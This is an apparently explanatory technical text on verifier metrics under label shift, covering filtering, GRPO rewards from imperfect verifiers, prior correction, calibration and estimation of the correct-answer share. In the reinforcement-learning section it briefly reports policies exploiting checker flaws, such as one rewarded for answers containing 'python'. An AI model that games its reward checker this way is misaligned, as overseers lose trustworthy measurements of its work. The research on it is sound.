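A change in the share of each class can reverse a comparison between two verifiers. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. Judge A found 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the harmless responses. Judge B found 57% and passed 92%. Judge B had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and higher F1 (0.47 against 0.45). If half of the responses had been violations and the judges' rates had stayed the same, Judge A would have had higher accuracy (0.81 against 0.75) and higher F1 (0.80 against 0.69). J is 0.61 for Judge A and 0.49 for Judge B in both cases.

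Collot and colleagues conclude that Judge A is the better judge. This is right for their purpose, comparing how often different models misbehave, because the difference a judge measures between two models is J times the true difference. But Judge B made 105 mistakes on those 1,000 responses and Judge A made 153, so someone who wanted the fewest mistakes on that mix, and thought all mistakes equally bad, should choose Judge B. Measures that don't depend on the share describe how well a verifier separates the classes, while accuracy and precision describe the results its users will get at one particular share.

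A verifier's accuracy can stay almost the same while its J falls, or rise while its J stays almost the same. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a verifier that compares a policy's internal activations with the averages for past correct and wrong solutions. On problems from the 2024 AIME, its accuracy was 80.9% on a policy that was right 45% of the time and 81.1% on a policy that was right 79% of the time, but its J fell from 0.60 to 0.41. When GPT-4o judged the final write-ups of the same two policies on the 2025 AIME, its accuracy was 59.2% for the weaker policy and 73.0% for the stronger one, although its J was about 0.19 for both. Liang and colleagues explain that a judge's failure to spot wrong answers lowers its accuracy less when there are fewer wrong answers. In both comparisons the TNR was lower for the stronger policy, so this was not pure label shift.

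### A self-verifier that is right 79.6% of the time

Yang and colleagues provide a more extreme example. They had Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a 7-billion-parameter policy already trained with reinforcement learning, judge its own solutions to the MATH-500 problems. It judged 79.6% of them correctly, but 81.9% of the solutions were correct, so accepting every solution would have been more accurate.

They also report an F1 score of 26.7 for this verifier. Their F1 is not the usual one. It is the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, so it doesn't move with the share. The paper gives no separate figures for the two classes, but two equations are enough to recover them:

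0.819 × TPR + 0.181 × TNR = 0.796

2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR) = 0.267

The calculation gives a TPR of about 0.94 and a TNR of about 0.16, so the verifier accepted nearly all the correct solutions but also about 84% of the wrong ones. The same calculation works for two further versions of the model, one with more GRPO training on solving problems and one with LaSeR's joint training in solving and judging, which gives extra weight to the rarer label.

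| Verifier | Policy accuracy | Verifier accuracy | F1 as Yang and colleagues define it | TPR (recovered) | TNR (recovered) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 81.9% | 79.6% | 26.7 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| After GRPO | 83.1% | 52.9% | 57.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| After LaSeR | 82.8% | 90.1% | 87.2 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Hypothetical: accepts everything | 81.9% | 81.9% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

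GRPO cut the verifier's accuracy from 79.6% to 52.9%, but its J, which was poor before training, improved slightly. The verifier had gone from accepting almost everything to rejecting half of the correct solutions, which lowers accuracy sharply when more than 80% of solutions are correct. Ordinary F1 would have been no better a guide than accuracy. With "correct" as the positive class, it is about 0.88 for the original verifier and 0.90 for accepting everything.

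The recovered figures are approximate because Yang and colleagues excluded solutions without a final answer when calculating the verifier's accuracy. The correct share among the judged solutions was therefore probably a little above 81.9%. If it was 85%, the original verifier's TPR would be 0.91 and its TNR would still be 0.16.

### Filtering

A system that filters solutions can ask the policy for new attempts until the verifier accepts one. If the policy has the same chance of success on every problem and can make as many attempts as it needs, the fraction of final answers that are correct equals the precision of acceptances. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement "verifier gain" and define it as the precision of acceptances minus the policy's accuracy. Substituting the formula for precision and simplifying gives

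gain = a × (1 − a) × J / (fraction accepted)

The gain is zero if J is zero, and it vanishes as a approaches 0 or 1. For the example verifier:

| Correct share | Gain | Cut in the error rate | Attempts per accepted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 51% | 2.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 74% | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 77% | 1.2 |

The gain in precision from filtering is largest when the share of correct solutions is about 0.32. At a share of 0.07, where the Qwen3-4B-Base run began, the gain would be only 0.18, because three quarters of the accepted solutions would still be wrong.

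The gain at a share of 0.95 is only 0.04 because just five points of error were left to remove, and the verifier removes nearly four of them. As the share rises, the fraction of errors that the filter removes grows from about half to more than three quarters, and filtering needs fewer extra attempts. Whether filtering is worth doing for an accurate policy depends on how much harm each remaining error does, which the gain alone does not measure. These results assume a constant TNR. If the remaining errors are harder to spot, the filter removes fewer of them.

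The results of Liang and colleagues allow a rough split between the effect of the higher correct share and the effect of changes in the verifier's TPR and TNR. Based on the rates they report on the 2024 AIME, the verifier's gain was about 0.38 for the weaker policy and 0.08 for the stronger one. If the TPR and TNR had stayed as they were for the weaker policy, the higher share would have lowered the gain to 0.16. The change in those rates accounts for the remaining drop to 0.08.

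Lu and colleagues tested the predicted gain in practice by pairing each of 12 models as policy with each of the same 12 as verifier. The policy tried each problem up to ten times, and the last attempt was kept if the verifier accepted none. Predicted and actual gains agreed well, and agreed better with ten attempts than with three, as expected from a formula that assumes unlimited attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that with a limit of N attempts, a verifier's false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most N times the false acceptance rate. With a small budget, a verifier with few false acceptances therefore does nearly as well as one with none, and the limit set by its precision only starts to matter with many attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) studies how to divide attempts among problems. On MATH-500, its method gained 2.5 points over a simple rotation with a perfect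 verifier and 1.1 to 1.7 points with an imperfect one.

In a wider comparison of 37 models on nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own solutions, and that stronger models did not gain more from it. Stronger verifiers did gain more when judging models from other families. They suggest that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

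The gain formula may explain part of this more simply. When a model checks its own solutions, a stronger verifier is also a stronger policy, so a rises and the possible gain falls. When it checks other families' solutions, its strength doesn't affect a. The share cannot explain everything, though, because Lu and colleagues also found that stronger models were more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

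### Reinforcement learning

When the verifier supplies the reward, the share has two effects, one on the average size of the training signal and one on where the signal comes from. Let the reward be 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one. A correct solution then earns TPR on average, and a wrong one earns 1 − TNR. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group, which in a large group is close to a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR). What remains is:

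- for a correct solution, (1 − a) × J on average
- for a wrong solution, −a × J on average

With a perfect checker, the two values are 1 − a and −a, so the imperfect verifier multiplies both by J, whatever the share. At a share of 0.95, correct solutions get 0.035 instead of 0.05, and wrong ones get −0.665 instead of −0.95. Raising TPR and the false acceptance rate by the same amount changes neither value, because the subtraction cancels the increase.

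The result comes from *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), which treats each problem as a choice among a few recurring kinds of solution, some correct and some wrong, and assumes that the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether a solution is correct. If J is positive, the correct share for the problem rises towards 1. If J is zero, the share doesn't change on average, and if J is negative, the policy gets worse. Noise in a verifier with positive J therefore affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. In experiments on Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter model, training switched from improving the policy to damaging it as J went from positive to negative.

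Gupta and Joshi collect mixed evidence from other studies. One team flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flipping. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped (J = 0.4), where the theory predicts slower learning. The theory also doesn't cover checker mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced the policy's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

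The share also re-enters the calculation through GRPO's second step, which divides by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rad and colleagues show that the gap between correct and wrong solutions is then J/σ. With a perfect checker, σ shrinks as the share approaches 1, so the division magnifies the signal from the few remaining errors. False rejections prevent this, because with a TPR of 0.90, σ cannot fall below 0.30 even when every solution is correct. The example verifier gives 70% of a perfect checker's signal at a share of 0.50 but only 45% at 0.95.

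This slows the last part of training most. Rad and colleagues derive an equation for how fast the correct share changes. By their equation, even with a perfect checker the share rises about 12 times more slowly at 0.95 than at 0.50. The equation also implies that, starting from 0.50, training with the example verifier takes 1.7 times as long as with a perfect checker to reach 0.95, 2.6 times as long to reach 0.99 and about 7 times as long to reach 0.999. In general, the wrong share eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time if there are no false rejections, but only in inverse proportion to training time if there are.

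In practice, false acceptances may do more damage earlier in training. Gupta and Joshi report that in programming experiments with J fixed at 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% when most mistakes were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, against 20.8% with clean rewards. This is consistent with the equation because a policy that solves a fifth of its problems produces mostly wrong solutions, and at such a low correct share false acceptances add more to σ than false rejections do.

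If the policy has a 0.95 chance of solving each problem, then 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 66%, of groups of eight solutions are entirely correct. With a perfect checker, the policy learns nothing from such a group, because every reward equals the group's average. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that a group of G solutions to a problem with success probability p gets identical rewards with probability p<sup>G</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. They also prove that if problems vary in difficulty, the share of groups with identical rewards is at least as high as this formula gives for the average success probability. In their run, with groups of four on GSM8K problems, 69% of the groups had identical rewards. The formula gives 32% for a uniform success rate of 25%, which was roughly the model's accuracy before training.

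An imperfect verifier produces a gradient from many all-correct groups. If it rejects each correct solution independently with probability 0.10, it rejects at least one of the eight in 57% of these groups (1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>). That gradient comes entirely from false rejections. If the verifier accepts seven solutions and rejects one, then after GRPO's subtraction and division the seven get +0.38 each and the rejected one gets −2.65, the same as if it had been the only wrong solution in the group. Altogether, 69% of groups at this share produce a gradient, and more than half of those contain no wrong solution.

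If the false rejections are spread randomly across correct solutions, the updates from these groups cancel out on average and only add noise. If they are concentrated on one kind of correct solution, the policy learns to avoid that kind. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English.

Real rejections are probably not independent within a group. For rule-based checkers, Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between failures on eight solutions to the same problem, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. If the example verifier's rejections were that correlated, only about 21% of all-correct groups would produce a gradient, compared with 57% if rejections were independent. The 21% estimate uses a beta-binomial model, in which each problem has its own rejection rate and the rates average 0.10.

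False rejections can also make the policy seem to have more left to learn than it does. *What Broke & Why* recommends tracking the fraction of groups with identical rewards, since a rising fraction means that the policy is running out of examples to learn from. At a correct share of 0.95, that fraction is 66% with a perfect checker and 31% with the example verifier, if its rejections are independent. The policy is the same in both cases, and most of the difference comes from groups in which the verifier rejected a correct solution.

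## Correcting the scores when the new share is known

Label shift multiplies every solution's odds of being correct by the same factor. A developer who knows the share of correct solutions before and after the shift can therefore apply that factor to the verifier's existing scores, a method called prior correction.

The formula follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. Let r be the verifier's score for a solution, calibrated at the source share, and r′ the score it should have at the target share. If L is the likelihood ratio of the solution's features, then

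r / (1 − r) = L × a<sub>S</sub> / (1 − a<sub>S</sub>)

r′ / (1 − r′) = L × a<sub>T</sub> / (1 − a<sub>T</sub>)

Dividing the second line by the first removes L, which nobody then has to estimate:

r′ / (1 − r′) = r / (1 − r) × [a<sub>T</sub> / (1 − a<sub>T</sub>)] / [a<sub>S</sub> / (1 − a<sub>S</sub>)]

Neural networks usually compute a score's logit, the logarithm of its odds, before the score itself. The developer can therefore correct the scores by adding the logarithm of the factor to every logit.

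Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-class formula. He also suggested that developers who don't yet know where a classifier will be used can train it on equal numbers of each class and correct the scores later. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

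Suppose a developer trained a verifier at a<sub>S</sub> = 0.5 and now uses it at a<sub>T</sub> = 0.9. The prior odds have gone from 1 to 9, so the correction multiplies the odds of each score by 9. A score of 0.2 has odds of 0.25, which become 2.25, a probability of 0.69. A score of 0.1 has odds of 1/9, which become 1, a probability of 0.5. The cut-off for "more likely correct than not" therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.1 on the verifier's original scale.

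If the developer trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, a<sub>S</sub> in the formula is 0.5, whatever the old policy's accuracy.

### More accurate, but catching fewer errors

Suppose a verifier gives only five different scores, all calibrated for a 0.50 share of correct solutions, and is run on 1,000 solutions, of which 900 are correct. Under label shift, the solutions are distributed across the five scores as follows.

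| Original score | Corrected score | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 27 | 57 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 54 | 24 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 216 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 513 | 3 |

The corrected scores match the fraction correct in each row, so the calibration error drops from 0.16 to zero. The correction also reduces the verifier's mistakes from 100 to 70 when it accepts solutions that score 0.5 or more. Without the correction, it makes as many mistakes as it would by accepting every solution.

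But the corrected verifier accepts 916 solutions instead of 838 and catches only 57 of the 100 wrong ones instead of 81, so its J falls from 0.72 to 0.54. The difference comes from the solutions with an original score of 0.20. Rejecting them would catch 24 errors but also reject 54 correct solutions, so accepting them leads to fewer mistakes. Once the share of correct solutions passes 0.95, even solutions scored 0.05 are more likely correct than not, and the corrected verifier accepts everything.

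The arithmetic is correct. A cut-off of 0.5 minimizes the number of mistakes, but someone who deploys a verifier to find rare errors usually has a different goal.

### Setting the cut-off from the costs

Let M be the cost of a missed error (accepting a wrong solution) and F the cost of a false alarm (rejecting a correct one). For a solution with corrected score r′, accepting costs (1 − r′) × M on average and rejecting costs r′ × F. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

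r′ ≥ M / (M + F)

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Equal costs give a cut-off of 0.5 on the corrected scores. If a missed error costs twenty times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 20/21, or 0.952. On the original scale, the correction alone would lower the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1, but the unequal costs raise it to 0.69 (odds of 20/9).

For the same 1,000 solutions, counting a false alarm as 1 and a missed error as 20:

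| Rule | Cut-off on the original score | Errors caught | False alarms | Total mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | none | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Corrected, cut-off 0.5 | 0.10 | 57 | 27 | 70 | 887 |
| Uncorrected, cut-off 0.5 | 0.50 | 81 | 81 | 100 | 461 |
| Corrected, cut-off 0.952 | 0.69 | 91 | 171 | 180 | 351 |

The cheapest rule makes the most mistakes. The most accurate rule costs two and a half times as much.

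The uncorrected verifier does fairly well here by luck. An original score of 0.5 corresponds to a corrected score of 0.9, which is the right cut-off when a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who leaves the scores and the cut-off alone therefore sets this ratio without noticing, and it rises as the policy improves, reaching 99 at a share of 0.99. To keep the ratio at 20, the developer should lower the cut-off on the original scale from 0.95 at a share of 0.50 to 0.69 at 0.90 and 0.17 at 0.99.

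The costs depend on what happens after a rejection. If every rejected solution goes to a human reviewer, the review costs the same whether or not the solution was wrong, so even a correct rejection has a cost. Elkan's general rule allows for this. Accepting then costs no more than rejecting when r′ is at least 1 minus the review cost divided by M, which gives a threshold of 0.95 if a missed error costs twenty times as much as a review.

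Accepting a wrong answer is sometimes no worse than rejecting it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examines a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with a language model scoring each proposed fix. When the agent had one attempt per issue, discarding fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the fraction of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The benchmark counts both a wrong fix and no fix as failures, so discarding fixes could only remove successes, and the best cut-off was zero. A lenient cut-off was best with two attempts and a stricter one with four or more, because another attempt was then likely to replace a rejected fix.

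### Why the scores must be calibrated first

The formula treats r as the true probability at the source share, so if r is wrong there, the corrected score is wrong too. Suppose an overconfident verifier doubles every logit, so that it gives 0.06 to solutions that are correct 20% of the time. Correcting for a move from 0.5 to 0.9 turns 0.06 into 0.36 instead of 0.69. Halving the logits before the correction gives 0.69, but halving them afterward gives 0.43, because that also halves the correction.

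The usual calibration methods fit a simple adjustment to the logits on held-out labelled solutions, choosing the parameters that give the lowest log loss.

| Method | Adjusted logit | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | logit / T | T |
| Platt scaling | A × logit + B | A and B |
| Prior correction | logit + log of the factor | none |

Temperature scaling makes scores more or less extreme but leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct a verifier that scores all answers too high. Platt scaling can, because its intercept B shifts every logit by the same amount. The fitted scores then average exactly the fraction of correct answers in the calibration set.

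Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that this difference matters for prior correction. After temperature scaling, their image classifiers' average predictions did not match the true class shares, even without any label shift. Their bias-corrected version adds a separate offset for each class, and with two classes it is the same as Platt scaling. In one test, a network graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, and the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%. With 1,500 images, correction raised accuracy by 1.6 points without calibration, 2.1 points after temperature scaling and 3.7 points after the bias-corrected version. They estimated the new share from the classifier's own scores, so better calibration helped both the estimate and the correction.

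Poor calibration may also explain why, in tests by Saerens and colleagues, classifiers corrected with the true shares did worse on two of three medical data sets than always guessing the more common class would have. They trained small neural networks on 50 cases of each class, then tested them where one class made up 20% of cases. Correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% on diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% on liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.6% on breast cancer. Always guessing the more common class would have scored 80%, and a corrected classifier with calibrated scores should do at least that well on average.

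Scores with a low calibration error can still be unfit for correction. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) distinguishes complete calibration from confidence calibration, which checks only the probability of the class the classifier chose. Suppose a verifier accepts half of its solutions with a score of 0.9 and rejects the rest with a score of 0.1. If 80% of the accepted solutions and none of the rejected ones are correct, its verdicts all have 90% confidence and are right 90% of the time, so it passes the confidence check. Multiplying the odds by a correction factor of 9 would still raise the rejected solutions' scores to 0.5, even though all of those solutions are wrong.

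Prior correction is Platt scaling with A fixed at 1 and B calculated from the two shares. A developer with labelled solutions from the new policy can therefore refit A and B on those solutions instead of applying the correction, since doing both would count the shift twice.

When Platt scaling is fitted on old solutions, B depends on the share of those solutions that were correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) fitted it on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems from four other models, of which 36% were correct, then froze the fit and used the scores as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B. Across 25,600 of Qwen3-1.7B's answers, the calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 when the score came from the same underlying model's ordinary token probabilities. When training used only problems that the policy mostly failed, the average score was 0.28, but only 17%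 of the policy's answers were correct.

Label shift would cause an error in that direction, since a fall in the share from 0.36 to 0.17 should multiply the odds by 0.36. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the area under the ROC curve also fell, from 0.956 to 0.89, and that area does not depend on the share. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

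Their results on code show that prior correction would move the scores in the wrong direction. Because 60% of the code answers were correct, the formula would multiply the odds by 2.7. But only 74% of the answers with a raw score above 0.9 were correct. The frozen fit already gives those answers at least 0.85, and prior correction would raise them to at least 0.94. Refitting on 100 labelled code answers instead cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

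### Verifiers that write a verdict

A generative verifier may return only "correct" or "wrong". The developer can still adjust these verdicts for the new share by using the verifier's precision as the score. With a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80, an accepted solution has a 0.82 chance of being correct when the share of correct solutions is 0.50, and a rejected one has a 0.11 chance. At a share of 0.90, these chances rise to 0.98 and 0.53, so even a rejected solution is slightly more likely to be correct than wrong.

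Running the verifier several times on the same solution and taking the fraction of acceptances gives a finer score than a single verdict. That fraction estimates the probability that the verifier accepts the solution, not the probability that the solution is correct.

- If its mistakes are independent from pass to pass, six acceptances and two rejections multiply the odds by 4.5<sup>6</sup> / 8<sup>2</sup>, or 130. The chance that the solution is correct is 0.99, although the fraction is 0.75.
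- If it always repeats its first verdict, eight acceptances are worth no more than one. The chance is 0.82, although the fraction is 1.

Real verdicts fall between these cases. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analyses the verdicts of eight language-model judges on MATH-500 solutions. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing a single call with the majority of nine, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The extra calls changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they raised it by 4.8 points with 64 candidates, because the judges agreed less often on the wrong answers.

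More passes reduce random variation in the average but leave any mistake that the passes share. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that using 16 evaluations instead of one raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a successful attempt to a failed one from 74.7% to 77.4%. They also replaced the single written rating with an average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, which reduces ties. This improves the ordering, but an average rating of 15 out of 20 still does not mean a 75% chance of being correct.

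As before, any of these scores can be corrected by fitting a mapping from score to probability on labelled solutions, then adjusting for the new share. Fractions of 0 and 1 need a small adjustment first, because their odds are zero and infinite, and multiplying by a correction factor leaves them unchanged. Adding half an acceptance and half a rejection to the counts turns eight acceptances out of eight into 0.94.

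Recent measurements support calibrating such scores. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) scores a solution by the fraction of its checkable claims that pass, which resembles a fraction of verdicts. On 484 held-out items, 81% of them correct, this score was overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.111. Platt scaling reduced the error to 0.060. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), on checking translations of problems into formal logic, reports a calibration error of 0.069 for its best generative verifier and describes the discriminative ones as poorly calibrated.

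Training can also teach a verifier to write a calibrated score. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, which had given high ratings to almost everything, to rate solutions from 0 to 10. Their reward uses log loss, which is lowest on average when the verifier reports the true probability. To avoid infinite penalties, they first convert a rating v to 0.1 + 0.08v. The best rating for a solution with an 80% chance of being correct is therefore 8.75, and dividing that by ten overstates the chance. The best rating is 10 for any chance of 90% or more, so prior correction cannot recover differences within that range.

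### What the correction leaves unchanged

The correction, like the shift, leaves the ranking of solutions unchanged, so it cannot improve best-of-N selection within a problem. It can improve a ranking across problems only if the factor differs between them because some problems have a higher correct share than others.

With a different cut-off, the original verifier would accept exactly the same solutions as the corrected one, so a developer who needs only verdicts can move the cut-off instead of correcting the scores. Correcting the scores is worthwhile when a procedure uses them as probabilities, such as a rule that stops sampling once a solution is 95% likely to be correct.

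Calibrating scores better can make them less effective as rewards in reinforcement learning. In the five-score example, correct solutions average 0.80 and wrong ones 0.20 before correction, and 0.94 and 0.53 after it, so the gap shrinks from 0.59 to 0.41. Standard GRPO would offset some of this shrinkage by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a variant without that division, so a smaller gap means a smaller update.

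## Estimating the correct share without an answer key

Prior correction requires the new share of correct solutions. If the problems have an answer key, the developer can run the answer checker on a sample of solutions and count the correct ones. Without a key, the easiest evidence to get is the verifier's output on the new solutions. This is enough under label shift because the verifier's TPR and TNR stay the same as those the developer measured on old, labelled solutions, so the share of correct solutions is the only unknown in the verifier's acceptance rate.

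### Working back from the acceptance rate

Let q be the fraction of the new solutions that the verifier accepts, which is the denominator in the formula for the precision of acceptances:

q = TPR × a + (1 − TNR) × (1 − a)

Solving for a gives

a = (q + TNR − 1) / J

If a verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80 accepts 83% of the new solutions, the estimated share of correct solutions is (0.83 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.90. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

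The acceptance rate q is a poor substitute for the correct share a. For this verifier q = 0.20 + 0.70a, which equals a only when the share is 0.67. The acceptance rate overestimates smaller shares and underestimates larger ones. It also understates progress, since raising the share from 0.50 to 0.90 raises the acceptance rate only from 0.55 to 0.83.

The estimated share falls between 0 and 1 only when the acceptance rate is between 0.20 and 0.90. If the verifier accepted 95% of 1,000 solutions, chance could not explain the excess, so its TPR or TNR must have changed. In small samples, the estimate can reach 1 by chance. With 200 solutions and a true share of 0.98, this happens more than a quarter of the time. An estimate of 1 makes the prior odds infinite, so prior correction raises every score to 1. A developer should therefore cap the estimate below 1.

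### Black Box Shift Estimation

Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of classes and call it Black Box Shift Estimation, because it uses only a classifier's outputs. They start from the confusion matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the fraction of labelled source examples that the classifier puts in class i and that belong to class j. Let μ be the list of fractions that the classifier puts in each class on the new data, and w the list of class weights, each the new share of a class divided by its old share. Under label shift

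μ = C w

so w = C<sup>−1</sup> μ. For the verifier above, with source data that were half correct, the equation reads

0.83 = 0.45 × w<sub>1</sub> + 0.10 × w<sub>0</sub>

0.17 = 0.05 × w<sub>1</sub> + 0.40 × w<sub>0</sub>

where w<sub>1</sub> is the weight for correct solutions and w<sub>0</sub> the weight for wrong ones. The solution is w<sub>1</sub> = 1.8 and w<sub>0</sub> = 0.2. Multiplying by the old shares gives 0.90 correct and 0.10 wrong, the same answer as the Rogan–Gladen formula.

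The method needs C to be invertible. With two classes, the determinant of C is a<sub>S</sub> × (1 − a<sub>S</sub>) × J, so C is invertible whenever the source data contain both classes and J is not zero. The verifier does not have to be accurate or calibrated.

Lipton and colleagues also bound the error. With high probability, the squared error of the estimated weights is at most a constant times

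(1/σ<sup>2</sup>) × [‖w‖<sup>2</sup> × log n / n + k × log m / m]

where n is the number of labelled source examples, m the number of unlabelled new ones, k the number of classes and σ the smallest singular value of C, which measures how far C is from being non-invertible. The estimate therefore gets worse with a weaker classifier, a larger shift or less data of either kind.

σ also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions in the source data. For the verifier above, 1/σ<sup>2</sup> is about 8 if half the source solutions were correct and about 280 if only 7% were, because the TPR is measured poorly from so few correct solutions. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend labelling equal numbers of each class when the future mix is unknown.

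Their paper also gives a test for whether the class shares have changed. Under the same assumptions, they have changed if and only if the distribution of the classifier's outputs has. A developer can compare the outputs on held-out source data with those on new data, using a standard test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. In an experiment on handwritten digits, with half the examples of one digit missing from the source data, this test detected the difference more often than a leading method that compared the images directly.

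For a verifier, the test needs a fair amount of data. A rise in the correct share from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the acceptance rate from 0.55 to 0.585. That difference is 1.6 standard errors with 1,000 solutions from each period, and 3.5 with 5,000. Changes other than label shift can also alter the verifier's outputs, so an alarm does not identify the cause. If shifts are sporadic, Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting the classifier only after an alarm, because an unnecessary correction can make the classifier worse.

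They also suggest checking the label-shift assumption by reweighting the labelled data with the estimated weights and seeing whether the result resembles the new data. Accept-or-reject verdicts are too coarse for this, because one unknown share can always be set to match one acceptance rate. A verifier with five possible scores has four independent frequencies to match with one unknown, so a bad fit can show up.

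### How precise the estimate is

Suppose first that the developer knows the TPR and TNR exactly. The only error then comes from having a finite number n of new solutions, and the standard error of the estimated share is

√(q(1 − q)/n) / J

With 1,000 solutions and q = 0.83, the standard error is 1.2 points for the acceptance rate and 1.7 points for the estimated correct share. The estimated share of wrong solutions is 10%, with a 95% interval from 6.7% to 13.3%. An original score of 0.1, calibrated at a correct share of 0.50, is corrected to 0.42 if 13.3% of solutions are wrong and to 0.61 if 6.7% are wrong.

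Dividing by J makes the estimate very imprecise when the verifier is weak. With a TPR and TNR of 0.60, J is 0.20 and the standard error is 7.8 points. Reducing it to 1.7 points would take about 21,000 solutions instead of 1,000.

In practice the TPR and TNR are also estimates. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the variance of the estimated share is

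[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − a)<sup>2</sup> × TNR(1 − TNR)/m<sub>0</sub> + a<sup>2</sup> × TPR(1 − TPR)/m<sub>1</sub>] / J<sup>2</sup>

where m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions with labels. With 100 of each and 1,000 unlabelled solutions, the standard error in the example rises from 1.7 to 4.3 points. The TPR accounts for 82% of the variance. When nearly all solutions are correct, a small mistake in the TPR looks like a large change in the number of wrong solutions.

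If the policy is accurate, most of the labelled solutions should therefore be correct. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed budget between correct and wrong solutions, based on the acceptance rate and the ratio of the verifier's two error rates. For the 200 labels in the example, the rule gives about 155 correct solutions and 45 wrong ones, which lowers the standard error to 3.6 points. An equal split is suited to cases where the future mix is unknown.

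If someone can label the new policy's solutions, counting the correct ones in a random sample may be better than using the verifier. With 200 labelled solutions and a correct share of 0.90, this estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the verifier-based estimate has lower variance, given the same number of labels and unlimited unlabelled solutions. If the TPR and TNR are equal, J must be at least 0.71 at a share of 0.50 and at least 0.86 at a share of 0.90. None of the seven language-model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

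Verifier developers are often in a better position than this comparison suggests, because an answer checker can label tens of thousands of old solutions with almost no effort. With that many labels, the errors in the estimated TPR and TNR are negligible. But these solutions come from problems with an answer key, and the estimate is for problems without one, so the method relies on the TPR and TNR being the same for both kinds of problem as well as for both policies.

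Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, criticizes the usual confusion-matrix method for returning a single number that hides the sampling noise. Kimura's version treats the labelled counts and the new verdict counts as random draws and returns a range of plausible shares. It also pools information across similar classes, which helps mainly when there are many classes.

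### Expectation–maximization

The acceptance rate counts a score of 0.55 the same as one of 0.99. Saerens and colleagues, who gave the many-class version of prior correction, also described an expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm that estimates the new share from the scores themselves. It alternates between guessing the missing labels and updating the share.

1. Calibrate the verifier on held-out source solutions, and take the source share as the first guess.
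2. Apply prior correction to every score on the new solutions, as if the current guess were the true share.
3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

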